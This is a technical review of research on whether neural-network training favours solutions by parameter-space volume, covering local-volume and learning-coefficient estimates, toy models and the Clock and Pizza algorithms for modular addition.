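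Trained networks can also differ from Bayesian samples when they learn no features. Mingard gave five-layer tanh networks very large starting weights, which put them in the chaotic regime. On MNIST, the mean error was 9.8% for trained networks and 41% for individual draws from the Gaussian process, but a majority vote among the draws would have had an error of about 10%. If the draws for one image have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and positive numbers give the right label, single draws are wrong 38% of the time but their average is right. The trained networks behaved like the average. According to Mingard, gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first, which suppresses much of the randomness in the starting weights.

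The CIFAR-10 result has two possible explanations. Training may not favour solutions in proportion to their parameter-space volume, or the Gaussian process may estimate that volume poorly for a network of ordinary width. In such a network, keeping only the random weights that fit the data can by itself favour particular hidden features. Random sampling would then also produce networks with structured features, which a Gaussian process would not capture.

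Recent theories take up this possibility by studying learned features within a Bayesian posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), which Mingard co-authored, considers Langevin training at temperature T with weight decay of strength γ. In the long run, the weights follow a posterior whose prior gives each weight a variance of T/γ. The relevant volume therefore depends on the temperature and weight decay rather than on the distribution of starting weights, which Mingard and colleagues had used to define P_B.

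These theories idealise training, since the noise in real SGD has more structure, as *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) also notes. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stages of ordinary SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are harder to reach than others. They find that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a "tempered" posterior (one that weights the loss differently from the standard posterior), adjusted for how accessible each place is. A later version of the abstract adds the condition that such a steady state exists. Their result concerns the spread of solutions within a region, not the choice between regions, which Scherlis and Belrose expect volume to govern. If different mechanisms occupy different regions, the choice between regions determines what a network learns.

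The amount of noise can change that choice. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which develops a Bayesian theory of how one kind of circuit forms, points out that removing all the noise and then training indefinitely can give a different result from training indefinitely with noise and then reducing the noise towards zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, A's share is 56% without noise, but about 9% in a long enough run with even a tiny amount of noise.

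## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Random sampling and the Gaussian-process approximation both estimate a function's volume across all of parameter space. Another approach measures the local volume around a single trained network, and it works even for networks that random sampling would never find.

### Distances in random directions

Huang and colleagues introduced the basic method, which Scherlis and Belrose adapted:

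1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move the weights in a straight line until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. A binary search finds this distance, the radius r.
3. Raise r to the power N, the number of weights, because volume in N dimensions grows as the Nth power of the radius.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

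Scherlis and Belrose usually stop when the KL divergence from the original network's outputs reaches 0.01 nats. KL divergence measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. At this cutoff, the altered network assigns about 1% less probability to the original network's typical predictions than the original does.

Measuring the region under the Gaussian distribution of starting weights gives the probability that a random draw lands in the neighbourhood. Ordinary volume can be infinite even without rescaling. In a set of small digit images, for example, several pixels had no effect on the network, so the weights attached to them could take any value.

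### Why the simple estimate is too small

The average over random directions is correct in expectation, but with any practical number of directions it is almost always far too small. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100^500, or 10^1000, times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so the short axes keep the radius in that direction close to √2. This gives an estimate of (√2)^1000, or about 10^150, times the volume of the ball, which is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. Directions that run almost entirely along the long axes would correct the average, but they are too rare to find by chance.

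When a network has millions of weights, the largest radius in the sample determines almost the whole estimate. With one million weights, for example, a radius 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4321 times as much volume. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that the simple estimate will usually be millions of orders of magnitude too small.

To find more of the long directions, they stretch each random direction along the weights that seem to matter least, then correct the volume for the stretching. In large networks, they identify these weights using the Adam optimiser's running average of each weight's squared gradient. A low average suggests that the loss is flat along that weight. If the neighbourhood were an ellipsoid and the stretching matched its shape perfectly, any single direction would give the exact volume.

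The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat their results as lower bounds and prefer whichever form of stretching gives the largest estimate. They don't know how close even the best estimates are to the true volumes.

### Pythia and the poisoned networks

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network within the cutoff is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or roughly 12 factors of ten per weight. The Gaussian gives little probability to large weights, so the estimate depends on where the network lies as well as on the width of its neighbourhood. This means that local volume measured this way partly reflects weight size, which is a rival explanation.

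Pythia's local volume fell during training, steeply at first and then more smoothly. This doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, which compares solutions with equal loss, because the network's loss was higher early in training.

Comparisons at low training loss are more informative. Huang and colleagues compared normal networks with "poisoned" ones, such as the network they trained to give wrong answers on a separate set of house-number photographs. They found that the low-loss regions around normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around poisoned ones. With 270,000 weights, a 9% difference in radius is enough to produce this ratio, and any systematic error in the radius is magnified in the same way.

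Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with an image classifier of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had more local volume than the normal one for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps. They suggest that the poisoned examples at first slowed the network's learning, which kept its volume high, and that the network later overfitted. The poisoned network also ended with less volume when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, which both networks classified equally well.

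These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they don't show that small volume is why ordinary training avoids poisoned solutions. Such solutions may also need larger weights or receive a weaker gradient signal.

Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing a task so that its simplest solution became sharp. A network had to separate red points from blue points arranged in rings. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, training consistently found a circular boundary. When the gap was narrow, a circle had to pass close to many points, so a small change in the weights would misclassify them. Training then produced irregular boundaries that picked out individual red points. However, a circular boundary in a narrow gap also needs larger weights to classify the nearby points confidently, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of weight size.

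### Why a sharper minimum can generalize better

Poisoned networks have less volume and make worse predictions. But when Fan and colleagues varied the amount of correctly labelled data, the networks with less volume made better predictions. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on a given dataset stayed below a cutoff, usually 0.1.

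On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images. Fan and colleagues measured the volume around each network using the loss on those 60 images alone, and found much more volume around the less accurate network.

This is possible because flatness on 60 images measures only how robustly a network fits those images. Suppose that, on a small dataset, a crude solution has a volume of 1,000 and an accurate one has a volume of 1. Training will probably find the crude solution. Adding images that the crude solution misclassifies pushes its loss above the cutoff, so its volume falls to zero. The accurate solution's volume may shrink too, say to 0.5, but it is now the larger one. More data thus helps by eliminating large regions that generalize poorly, without making the good region flatter.

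The image experiments support this account. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, networks trained on a given amount of data had more volume in that dataset's landscape than networks trained on more data. The largest radius also shrank as a power of the dataset size. For the standard MNIST network the exponent was about -0.18, so ten times as much data reduced the radius by about a third. With roughly 235,000 weights, this reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends on the method, and was -0.26 with a loss cutoff of 0.01. Adding mislabelled images reduced the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

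The pattern did not hold on two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that such small solutions could be numerous enough to have the most total volume, but they did not count them. They also note that the volumes varied about as much between seeds as between dataset sizes.

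Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and local volume fell steadily. They argue that training reaches the larger-volume region first because it is easier to find, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis but doesn't explain why training later leaves that region. These runs used AdamW, which applies weight decay, so a preference for smaller weights could be part of the reason.

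### Estimating the learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) estimates the learning coefficient λ, the exponent in V(c) ~ c^λ, by adding noise to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

Their method is Langevin dynamics on random batches of data, with an added pull towards the trained network that keeps the samples in the region of interest. The estimate is

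λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples - loss of the trained network)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n sets the strength of the noise. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise of 0.02 in the loss gives a λ of about 92.

The formula follows from the scaling law. If volume grows as c^λ, the volume with excess loss close to c is proportional to c^(λ-1). The sampler weights this volume by e^(-nβc), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), provided the pull is weak enough to ignore. Multiplying by nβ gives λ.

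Lau and colleagues found that the estimator was accurate on networks without nonlinear units, where λ is known exactly, for sizes up to 100 million weights. The true λ is unknown for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared only relative estimates. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to solutions with lower λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. The optimiser's settings therefore affect the geometry of the solution it finds, which wouldn't happen if training sampled zero-loss solutions by volume.

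| | Local volume | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Size of the region at a chosen cutoff | Rate at which the region shrinks as the cutoff falls |
| Usual criterion | Outputs stay close to the original network's | Training loss stays low |
| Method | Distances along straight lines | Loss of noisy samples |
| Main uncertainty | How far the estimate falls below the true value | Accuracy in networks where theory gives no value |

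The two measures can rank networks differently because the learning coefficient leaves out the constant that multiplies c^λ. That constant may matter a great deal for local volume. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the volume changed roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2, as it would in a simple bowl that curves in every direction. If two networks of the same size both follow this rule, their local volumes can differ only because of the constant. Estimates of λ from the training loss are usually well below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their exponent is higher because their output criterion is stricter or because the Gaussian limits the contribution of flat directions.

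### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that most measures of flatness can change while the function stays the same. For example, scaling one layer of a ReLU network up by α and the next down by α changes the curvature of the loss but not the function.

Weights that give the same function can have very different loss curvature. For example, suppose a model with two weights has output w1w2x and loss (w1w2 - 1)^2. Every point (α, 1/α) gives the same function, but the steepest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). A large enough α makes the curvature arbitrarily high.

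Switching from curvature to ordinary volume doesn't solve the problem either. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, unless one of its layers is entirely zero, so volume can't rank these minima. If both layers have the same number of weights, repeated rescaling turns a small low-loss box into an endless series of separate boxes with equal volumes, so their total volume is infinite. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates can make any chosen minimum look flat or sharp, so a claim about flatness means little unless the coordinates are specified.

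Fan and colleagues calculate that, in the two-weight model, measuring only along straight lines from the minimum gives the same area at every scale. They leave open whether this holds more generally, but it can't hold when the layers have different numbers of weights. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α keeps straight lines straight and multiplies volume by α^(n1 - n2), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of weights in the two layers. In their MNIST network, α = 2 would increase the volume by about 50,000 orders of magnitude, more than the effect of a tenfold change in the amount of data. Fan and colleagues avoid this by scaling the random changes in each layer to the size of its weights.

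The more general reply is to measure a region's volume by its probability under the distribution of starting weights. This distribution isn't arbitrary for a question about training, because the runs start from it. Changing coordinates also changes the distribution, so the probability of each region stays the same. Smith and Le make the same argument about Bayesian evidence, the total probability that a model assigns to the training data. Rescaling the weights requires rescaling the prior, and the two effects cancel. They caution that approximations of the evidence based on local curvature can still change.

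This reply fully answers the objection for the total volume P(f), but only partly for local volume. If the starting weights in the two-weight model have variance 1, their probability density is about 10^21 times lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Two networks that compute the same function in the same way can therefore have very different local volumes.

Training may rarely stay at such lopsided points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 500 MNIST images, kept training for about 500 passes after it fitted them all, and then rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness jumped, but further training quickly reduced it, and the network returned to nearly the same function. This suggests that local volumes of ordinarily trained networks are more comparable than the objection implies.

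The learning coefficient λ avoids the problem in another way. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Such a change stretches a small region by a finite factor, which alters the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent.

### From one neighbourhood to a mechanism

Local volume describes the neighbourhood of one network, whereas the total volume of a mechanism includes every region of parameter space where networks use it. Some of these regions are copies of one another. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function, so a layer of 256 different units has 256!, or about 10^507, equivalent arrangements. These copies largely cancel out in comparisons between networks with the same architecture. The number of regions that aren't copies of one another doesn't cancel, and neither local volume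 nor the learning coefficient measures it.

A neighbourhood may also not match a mechanism. Scherlis and Belrose define a neighbourhood by the network's outputs, so it excludes networks that use the same mechanism but make noticeably different predictions. It could also include networks that use a different mechanism, if the weights can reach them in a straight line without changing the outputs much.

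The chance that training reaches a mechanism depends on the mechanism's basin of attraction, so even its total volume would not give that chance. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the probability of drawing starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour. This would be almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour, and comparing it with the volume of the final region would test the hypothesis directly.

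## Small models where volume was used to predict the solution

Predicting which solution a network will learn is a stricter test than measuring the volume around a solution that training has already found. In some small models, researchers can list the possible solutions, score each by its loss and its learning coefficient λ, and check which one training reaches.

### When the preferred solution switches

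The predictions come from the free-energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples and the solution with the lowest F has the most posterior probability. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. Each extra example adds 0.01 to B's advantage, while the penalty for its higher λ grows only as 5 log n. The two balance when

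0.01n = 5 log n

With natural logarithms, B becomes more probable than A at about 4,200 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 1,000 examples, A is tens of billions of times as probable as B, and at 10,000 examples, B is about 10^23 times as probable as A.

If the two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is always favored, by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. A difference of 1/2 gives a factor of 10 at n = 100 examples and 100 at n = 10,000. A difference of 5 gives a factor of 10^20 at n = 10,000.

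These figures leave out the constants in the formula. If the constants made A 20 times as probable, the switch in the first example would move from about 4,200 examples to about 4,500. The constants matter more when the difference in λ is small.

The formula describes a Bayesian posterior rather than gradient descent, so some researchers apply it to training by treating the amount of training as a stand-in for n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for example, uses a version of the formula to predict that networks trained by trial and error will move from simple policies that miss much of the available reward to complex ones that miss little. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether this kind of geometry predicts which solution gradient descent finds.

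### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network with 18 parameters. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. "Superposition" means representing more features than there are dimensions, which is possible here because only one input is on at a time. Twelve of the parameters are the coordinates of six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and the other six are biases.

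The candidate solutions are regular polygons. In a pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input, while in a hexagon the network represents all six inputs. Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and calculated λ exactly for three of them.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
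| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The pentagon has a lower λ than the hexagon because the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, which adds 3/2 to λ.

Based on the loss and λ alone, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, a bell-shaped distribution that makes large weights improbable. The hexagon needs longer arrows, so the constant lowers its predicted probability and moves the predicted switch to 601 examples. When they sampled the posterior with different numbers of examples, the most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

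The theory successfully predicted this number without fitting any parameters to the outcome. In a version with five inputs, it also correctly predicted that one variant of the square would never dominate, even though that variant has a lower loss than the ordinary square. But the constant for weight size accounts for about a quarter of the 601 examples, so the result doesn't distinguish volume from weight size as the explanation.

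Gradient descent matched the theory less well. Chen and colleagues ran SGD 30 times on 1,000 training examples, starting close to various squares, and about a quarter of the runs moved from one polygon to another. Some went from a square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive sixth bias. Every move lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ, just like the posterior's switches when n increases.

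This order is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lower loss generally goes with a higher λ among these polygons. An optimiser that only reduced the loss would therefore pass through them in much the same order. The researchers also chose starting points with a high loss to make the moves easier to see, and they had only rough estimates of λ for the squares.

SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the theory had predicted that switch well for the posterior. The formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a move may be missing from training because the two regions are far apart, because a high barrier separates them, or because the move is very unlikely at any given step. They therefore propose only that moves seen in training have counterparts in the posterior, without claiming the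 reverse.

Even Langevin dynamics takes unrealistically long to cross high barriers. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) adds that λ changes the average time to leave a solution even when the barrier height is fixed.

The polygon study does concern mechanisms, because Chen and colleagues classified the solutions by their weights. But the polygons have different losses, so the study doesn't show how training produces one mechanism rather than another that fits the data equally well.

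### Recalling tasks or using a general rule

Another group of studies looks at in-context linear regression in transformers, the design used in language models. "In-context" means that the network works out a pattern from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Each input contains up to 16 noisy examples of one hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

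The experiment goes back to Raventós and colleagues (2023), who drew a fixed set of M hidden rules and trained transformers only on those. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, describe two strategies that such a network can use:

- It can recall the M training rules, check how well each one fits the examples, and average them accordingly. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution.
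- It can estimate the rule directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method. This also works for rules that were not in the training set.

Raventós and colleagues found that fully trained transformers behaved like the recall strategy when M was small and like ridge regression when M was large. Panwar and colleagues (2024) later showed that at intermediate values of M, a network could start to behave like ridge regression and then stop doing so.

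Carroll and colleagues studied this fading in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps on 1 to 32,768 rules. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the recall strategy, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With 128 rules, performance on new rules was best at about step 14,700 and then got worse.

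The free-energy formula could explain this. At intermediate M, recall should have a lower loss but a higher λ, since the network has to store every rule. Ridge regression would then be favored at first, and recall later. A larger M narrows the gap in loss and should widen the gap in λ, which delays the switch.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the networks at the end of training. For the recall networks, λ rose with M and passed ridge regression's value at about the M where the fading began. This is independent evidence for the explanation, because they measured λ instead of choosing it to fit the training curves. But they predicted only the direction of the changes, not the step at which a network would switch. They also used the same starting weights for every value of M, so the main results don't show how much the outcome varies between seeds.

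Some results don't fit the explanation well. The estimated λ for recall stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which the researchers had not expected. They could not measure it for large M because no network there learned to recall the rules. The formula also implies that networks should eventually switch to recall at every finite M, since its loss is always at least slightly lower, but networks trained on more than a few hundred rules never switched from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons without settling on one: the networks may have been too small or trained too briefly, they may have become less able to change late in training, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian formula.

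They also identified the strategies by comparing the networks' predictions with those of the two ideal methods, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks carried out either strategy, or whether two networks that behaved like ridge regression used the same circuit.

### Predicting the mix of strategies

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made numerical predictions for the same kind of choice. They studied linear regression, classification, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the proportion of each colour. In each case, they compared a memorising strategy, based on the particular tasks used in training, with a generalising strategy, based on the wider distribution those tasks came from.

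Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1-α) × (loss advantage of memorising) - log 2 × (K_M^β - K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing strategies. When η is 0, the two strategies have equal weight, and when η is 2, memorizing has 88% of the weight. Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the output is close to the generalizing strategy. The loss term grows with N and can eventually exceed the complexity term.

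The model has three free parameters: the exponent α sets how quickly extra training loses its effect, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ scales the loss term. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all three to the transformer's own predictions, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then also tested the fitted model on conditions they had left out of the fit.

Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression. The average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

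The model also predicts when memorizing will overtake generalizing, which happens when η reaches zero. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps before this happens. In the urn task, the number of steps did grow faster than linearly with the number of training tasks, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

This is good evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity, but K does not measure volume. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated K by compressing the code and data needed for each strategy, so K is the same for every network. The fitted exponent β has to account for how hard the strategy is for a particular transformer, and it fell exponentially as the hidden layers became wider. A volume measurement ought to predict this effect of architecture, but here the effect is captured by a parameter fitted afterwards.

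This comparison is also between outputs. A network whose predictions look like a 70:30 average of two strategies does not necessarily contain two separate circuits. The two strategies also usually differ in loss.

### Two bracket rules with equal loss

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) come closer to testing which of several equal-loss solutions training produces. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly formed, a task from Li and colleagues (2025). The training set left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule a network follows, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

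Wang and Murfet wanted to change which rule networks learned by changing its λ. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 30 trained networks that ranged from pure counting to correct nesting.
2. For each training sequence, they estimated how giving it more weight would change λ for each rule.
3. They generated more sequences of the kinds that affected the two rules most differently. One kind, "almost nested", is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Both rules reject it.
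4. They measured λ for 15 of the original networks on each modified dataset, then trained 100 new networks on each.

The table gives average accuracy on the sequences left out of training. It is near 1 for a network that checks nesting and near 0 for one that counts.

| Training data | Change in λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
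| More "almost equal" sequences | Lower for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the networks towards the rule whose λ had improved relative to the other rule's. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet measured the changes in λ on existing networks, so the measurements did not depend on which rule the new networks learned.

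The "almost equal" dataset, however, did not change λ as intended. Wang and Murfet designed it to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for nesting instead. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes of this size. The measured λ still predicted the correct direction.

Besides changing the volume, the extra sequences changed the gradients from the first step of training, which could have made the network learn one rule faster than the other. Retraining on the new data can't distinguish this from an effect of λ.

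The proportions are also a problem for a literal reading of the volume hypothesis. With 10,000 training examples, a difference of just 1 in λ should make one rule 10,000 times as probable as the other, unless the constants offset it. Yet training on the original data produced substantial numbers of both kinds of network. Either the two rules had almost the same free energy, or training did not sample them in proportion to the posterior. Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of the change, not the share of networks that would learn each rule, and they describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

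In another experiment, they did look inside the network, a language model with three million parameters. They studied the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. Removing the training signal from repeated phrases almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving that signal more weight made the circuit form sooner. But removing the examples that teach a circuit should suppress it under almost any theory of training.

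### Memorising before generalizing

Grokking, in which a network moves from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one, is another case where the competing solutions have nearly equal training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tracked λ through this change in networks that learned to add modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak after the networks had fitted the training data, then fell as test accuracy improved. This agrees with the prediction that, at equal loss, networks end up at the solution with the lower λ, but the study only measured λ during training and did not use it to forecast the outcome.

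The formula doesn't explain why the networks memorised first. If the generalising solution has an equal loss and a lower λ, the formula should favour it at every n, apart from the effect of the constants. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own account, which explains increases in complexity but not the decrease seen in grokking. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimiser but don't analyse it.

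Cullen and colleagues' theoretical values for λ also don't establish the ranking. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, their formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for generalizing, the opposite of the order they propose. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula for memorizing treats the first layer of weights as frozen. They note that λ for the generalizing solution would be lower if the network effectively used fewer hidden units, but the network would have to use no more than about a third of them for λ to fall below even the upper limit for memorizing. In their experiments, the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, so wider networks were not reusing a small solution and leaving the extra units idle, though they could have been using a constant fraction of their units.

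## Which algorithm networks learn for modular addition

The two bracket rules give different answers on some sequences, so researchers can distinguish them by their outputs. Algorithms for modular addition are harder to distinguish because networks that get every sum right can still compute the sums differently. Researchers disagree about whether these differences amount to separate algorithms.

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers, a and b, and taking the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face p is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Experiments usually use a prime p, such as 59. The network receives a and b as two symbols, with no information about their size or order. It scores each of the p possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its answer. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all.

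For each symbol, the network learns a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings often place the symbols on circles, with the symbol a at the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k = 1, the symbols 0, 1, 2 and so on appear in order around the circle. If k = 3, consecutive symbols are three places apart. Networks of this kind usually have several circles with different frequencies.

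### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer solved the task by adding angles on these circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* names this algorithm the Clock. On a 12-hour face with k = 1, each hour is 30°. So 9 is at 270°, the point (0, -1), and 5 is at 150°, the point (-0.87, 0.5). Two formulas from trigonometry combine the coordinates:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb - sin wa sin wb

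sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

They give the point (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60°, the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b - c)), which is highest for the answer at that position. Here the answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with attention, which moves information between positions in the input and scales it by weights that also depend on the input.

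### Averaging points

The other algorithm, the Pizza, uses absolute values instead of multiplication. It starts from the average of the two points, which for 9 and 5 is (-0.43, -0.25). This point is at 210°, halfway between 150° and 270°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2. In general,

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a - b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

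All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre of the circle. For example, 1 + 1 also gives 2, and its average is at 30°, opposite 210°. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation |cos t| - |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU units can compute the absolute values, because |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x). If the average is the point (x, y), the network computes two numbers, which for 9 + 5 are

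|x| - |y| = 0.18

(|x + y| - |x - y|)/√2 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at 63°, closer to 2 than to any other hour. The score for each answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a - b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the average from the centre. That distance is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.5 for 9 + 5. It is zero for 9 + 3, because those two points are opposite each other. The averages of all opposite pairs are at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums.

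When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, numbers that are 29 apart have a factor of 0.03. On a circle with k = 2, the same two numbers are almost at the same point, and the factor is above 0.99. A second circle can therefore give a large factor for pairs that have a small one on the first.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when a wide network uses every frequency equally. It assumes units that square their inputs, which leaves a similar extra factor. The errors of individual units then cancel, except for two false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct answer, 11, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The false peaks at 6 and 16 each score 4.75, and every other answer scores -1.

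### Telling Clock and Pizza apart

*The Clock and the Pizza* compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always combines the two symbols with the same weights and so can't multiply them.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

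Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b. The effects are the same in the Pizza algorithm, where only the sum of the two embeddings matters, but not in the Clock algorithm, where the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

Distance irrelevance is the typical variation in the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference a - b, divided by the variation in that score among all pairs. A low value means that a - b largely determines the score, as the Pizza algorithm's extra factor implies.

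The researchers also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. For each of the three main circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, this network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a - b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a - b.

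These tests work because the two networks give the same answers but different scores. Clock and Pizza compute the same function, and so share one prior probability P(f), if a function is defined only by its answers. If it is defined by its scores, they compute different functions, and comparing their outputs could in principle tell them apart.

### The effect of attention and width

To find out when each algorithm appears, the researchers introduced an "attention rate" that blends constant attention (rate 0) with ordinary attention (rate 1), and trained many one-layer transformers at different rates. Among networks with circular embeddings, low rates gave Pizza and high rates gave Clock, with a clear switch between them. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks. Following this trend, the researchers trained networks of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention and, after several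 tries, found one that had learned Pizza.

They explain the trend by saying that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more powerful relative to its attention, because each attention weight remains a single number. This explanation is compatible with the volume hypothesis, because changing the attention rate or the width changes the parameter-function map and therefore the volume of each mechanism. But these changes also affect the size of the weights each mechanism needs and the gradients it receives, so the switch between mechanisms doesn't show which of the three matters.

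Most of the networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict and required the four main components of the embeddings to match pure waves almost exactly. But some of the other networks arranged their symbols along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

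### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues see Clock and Pizza as versions of the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7.

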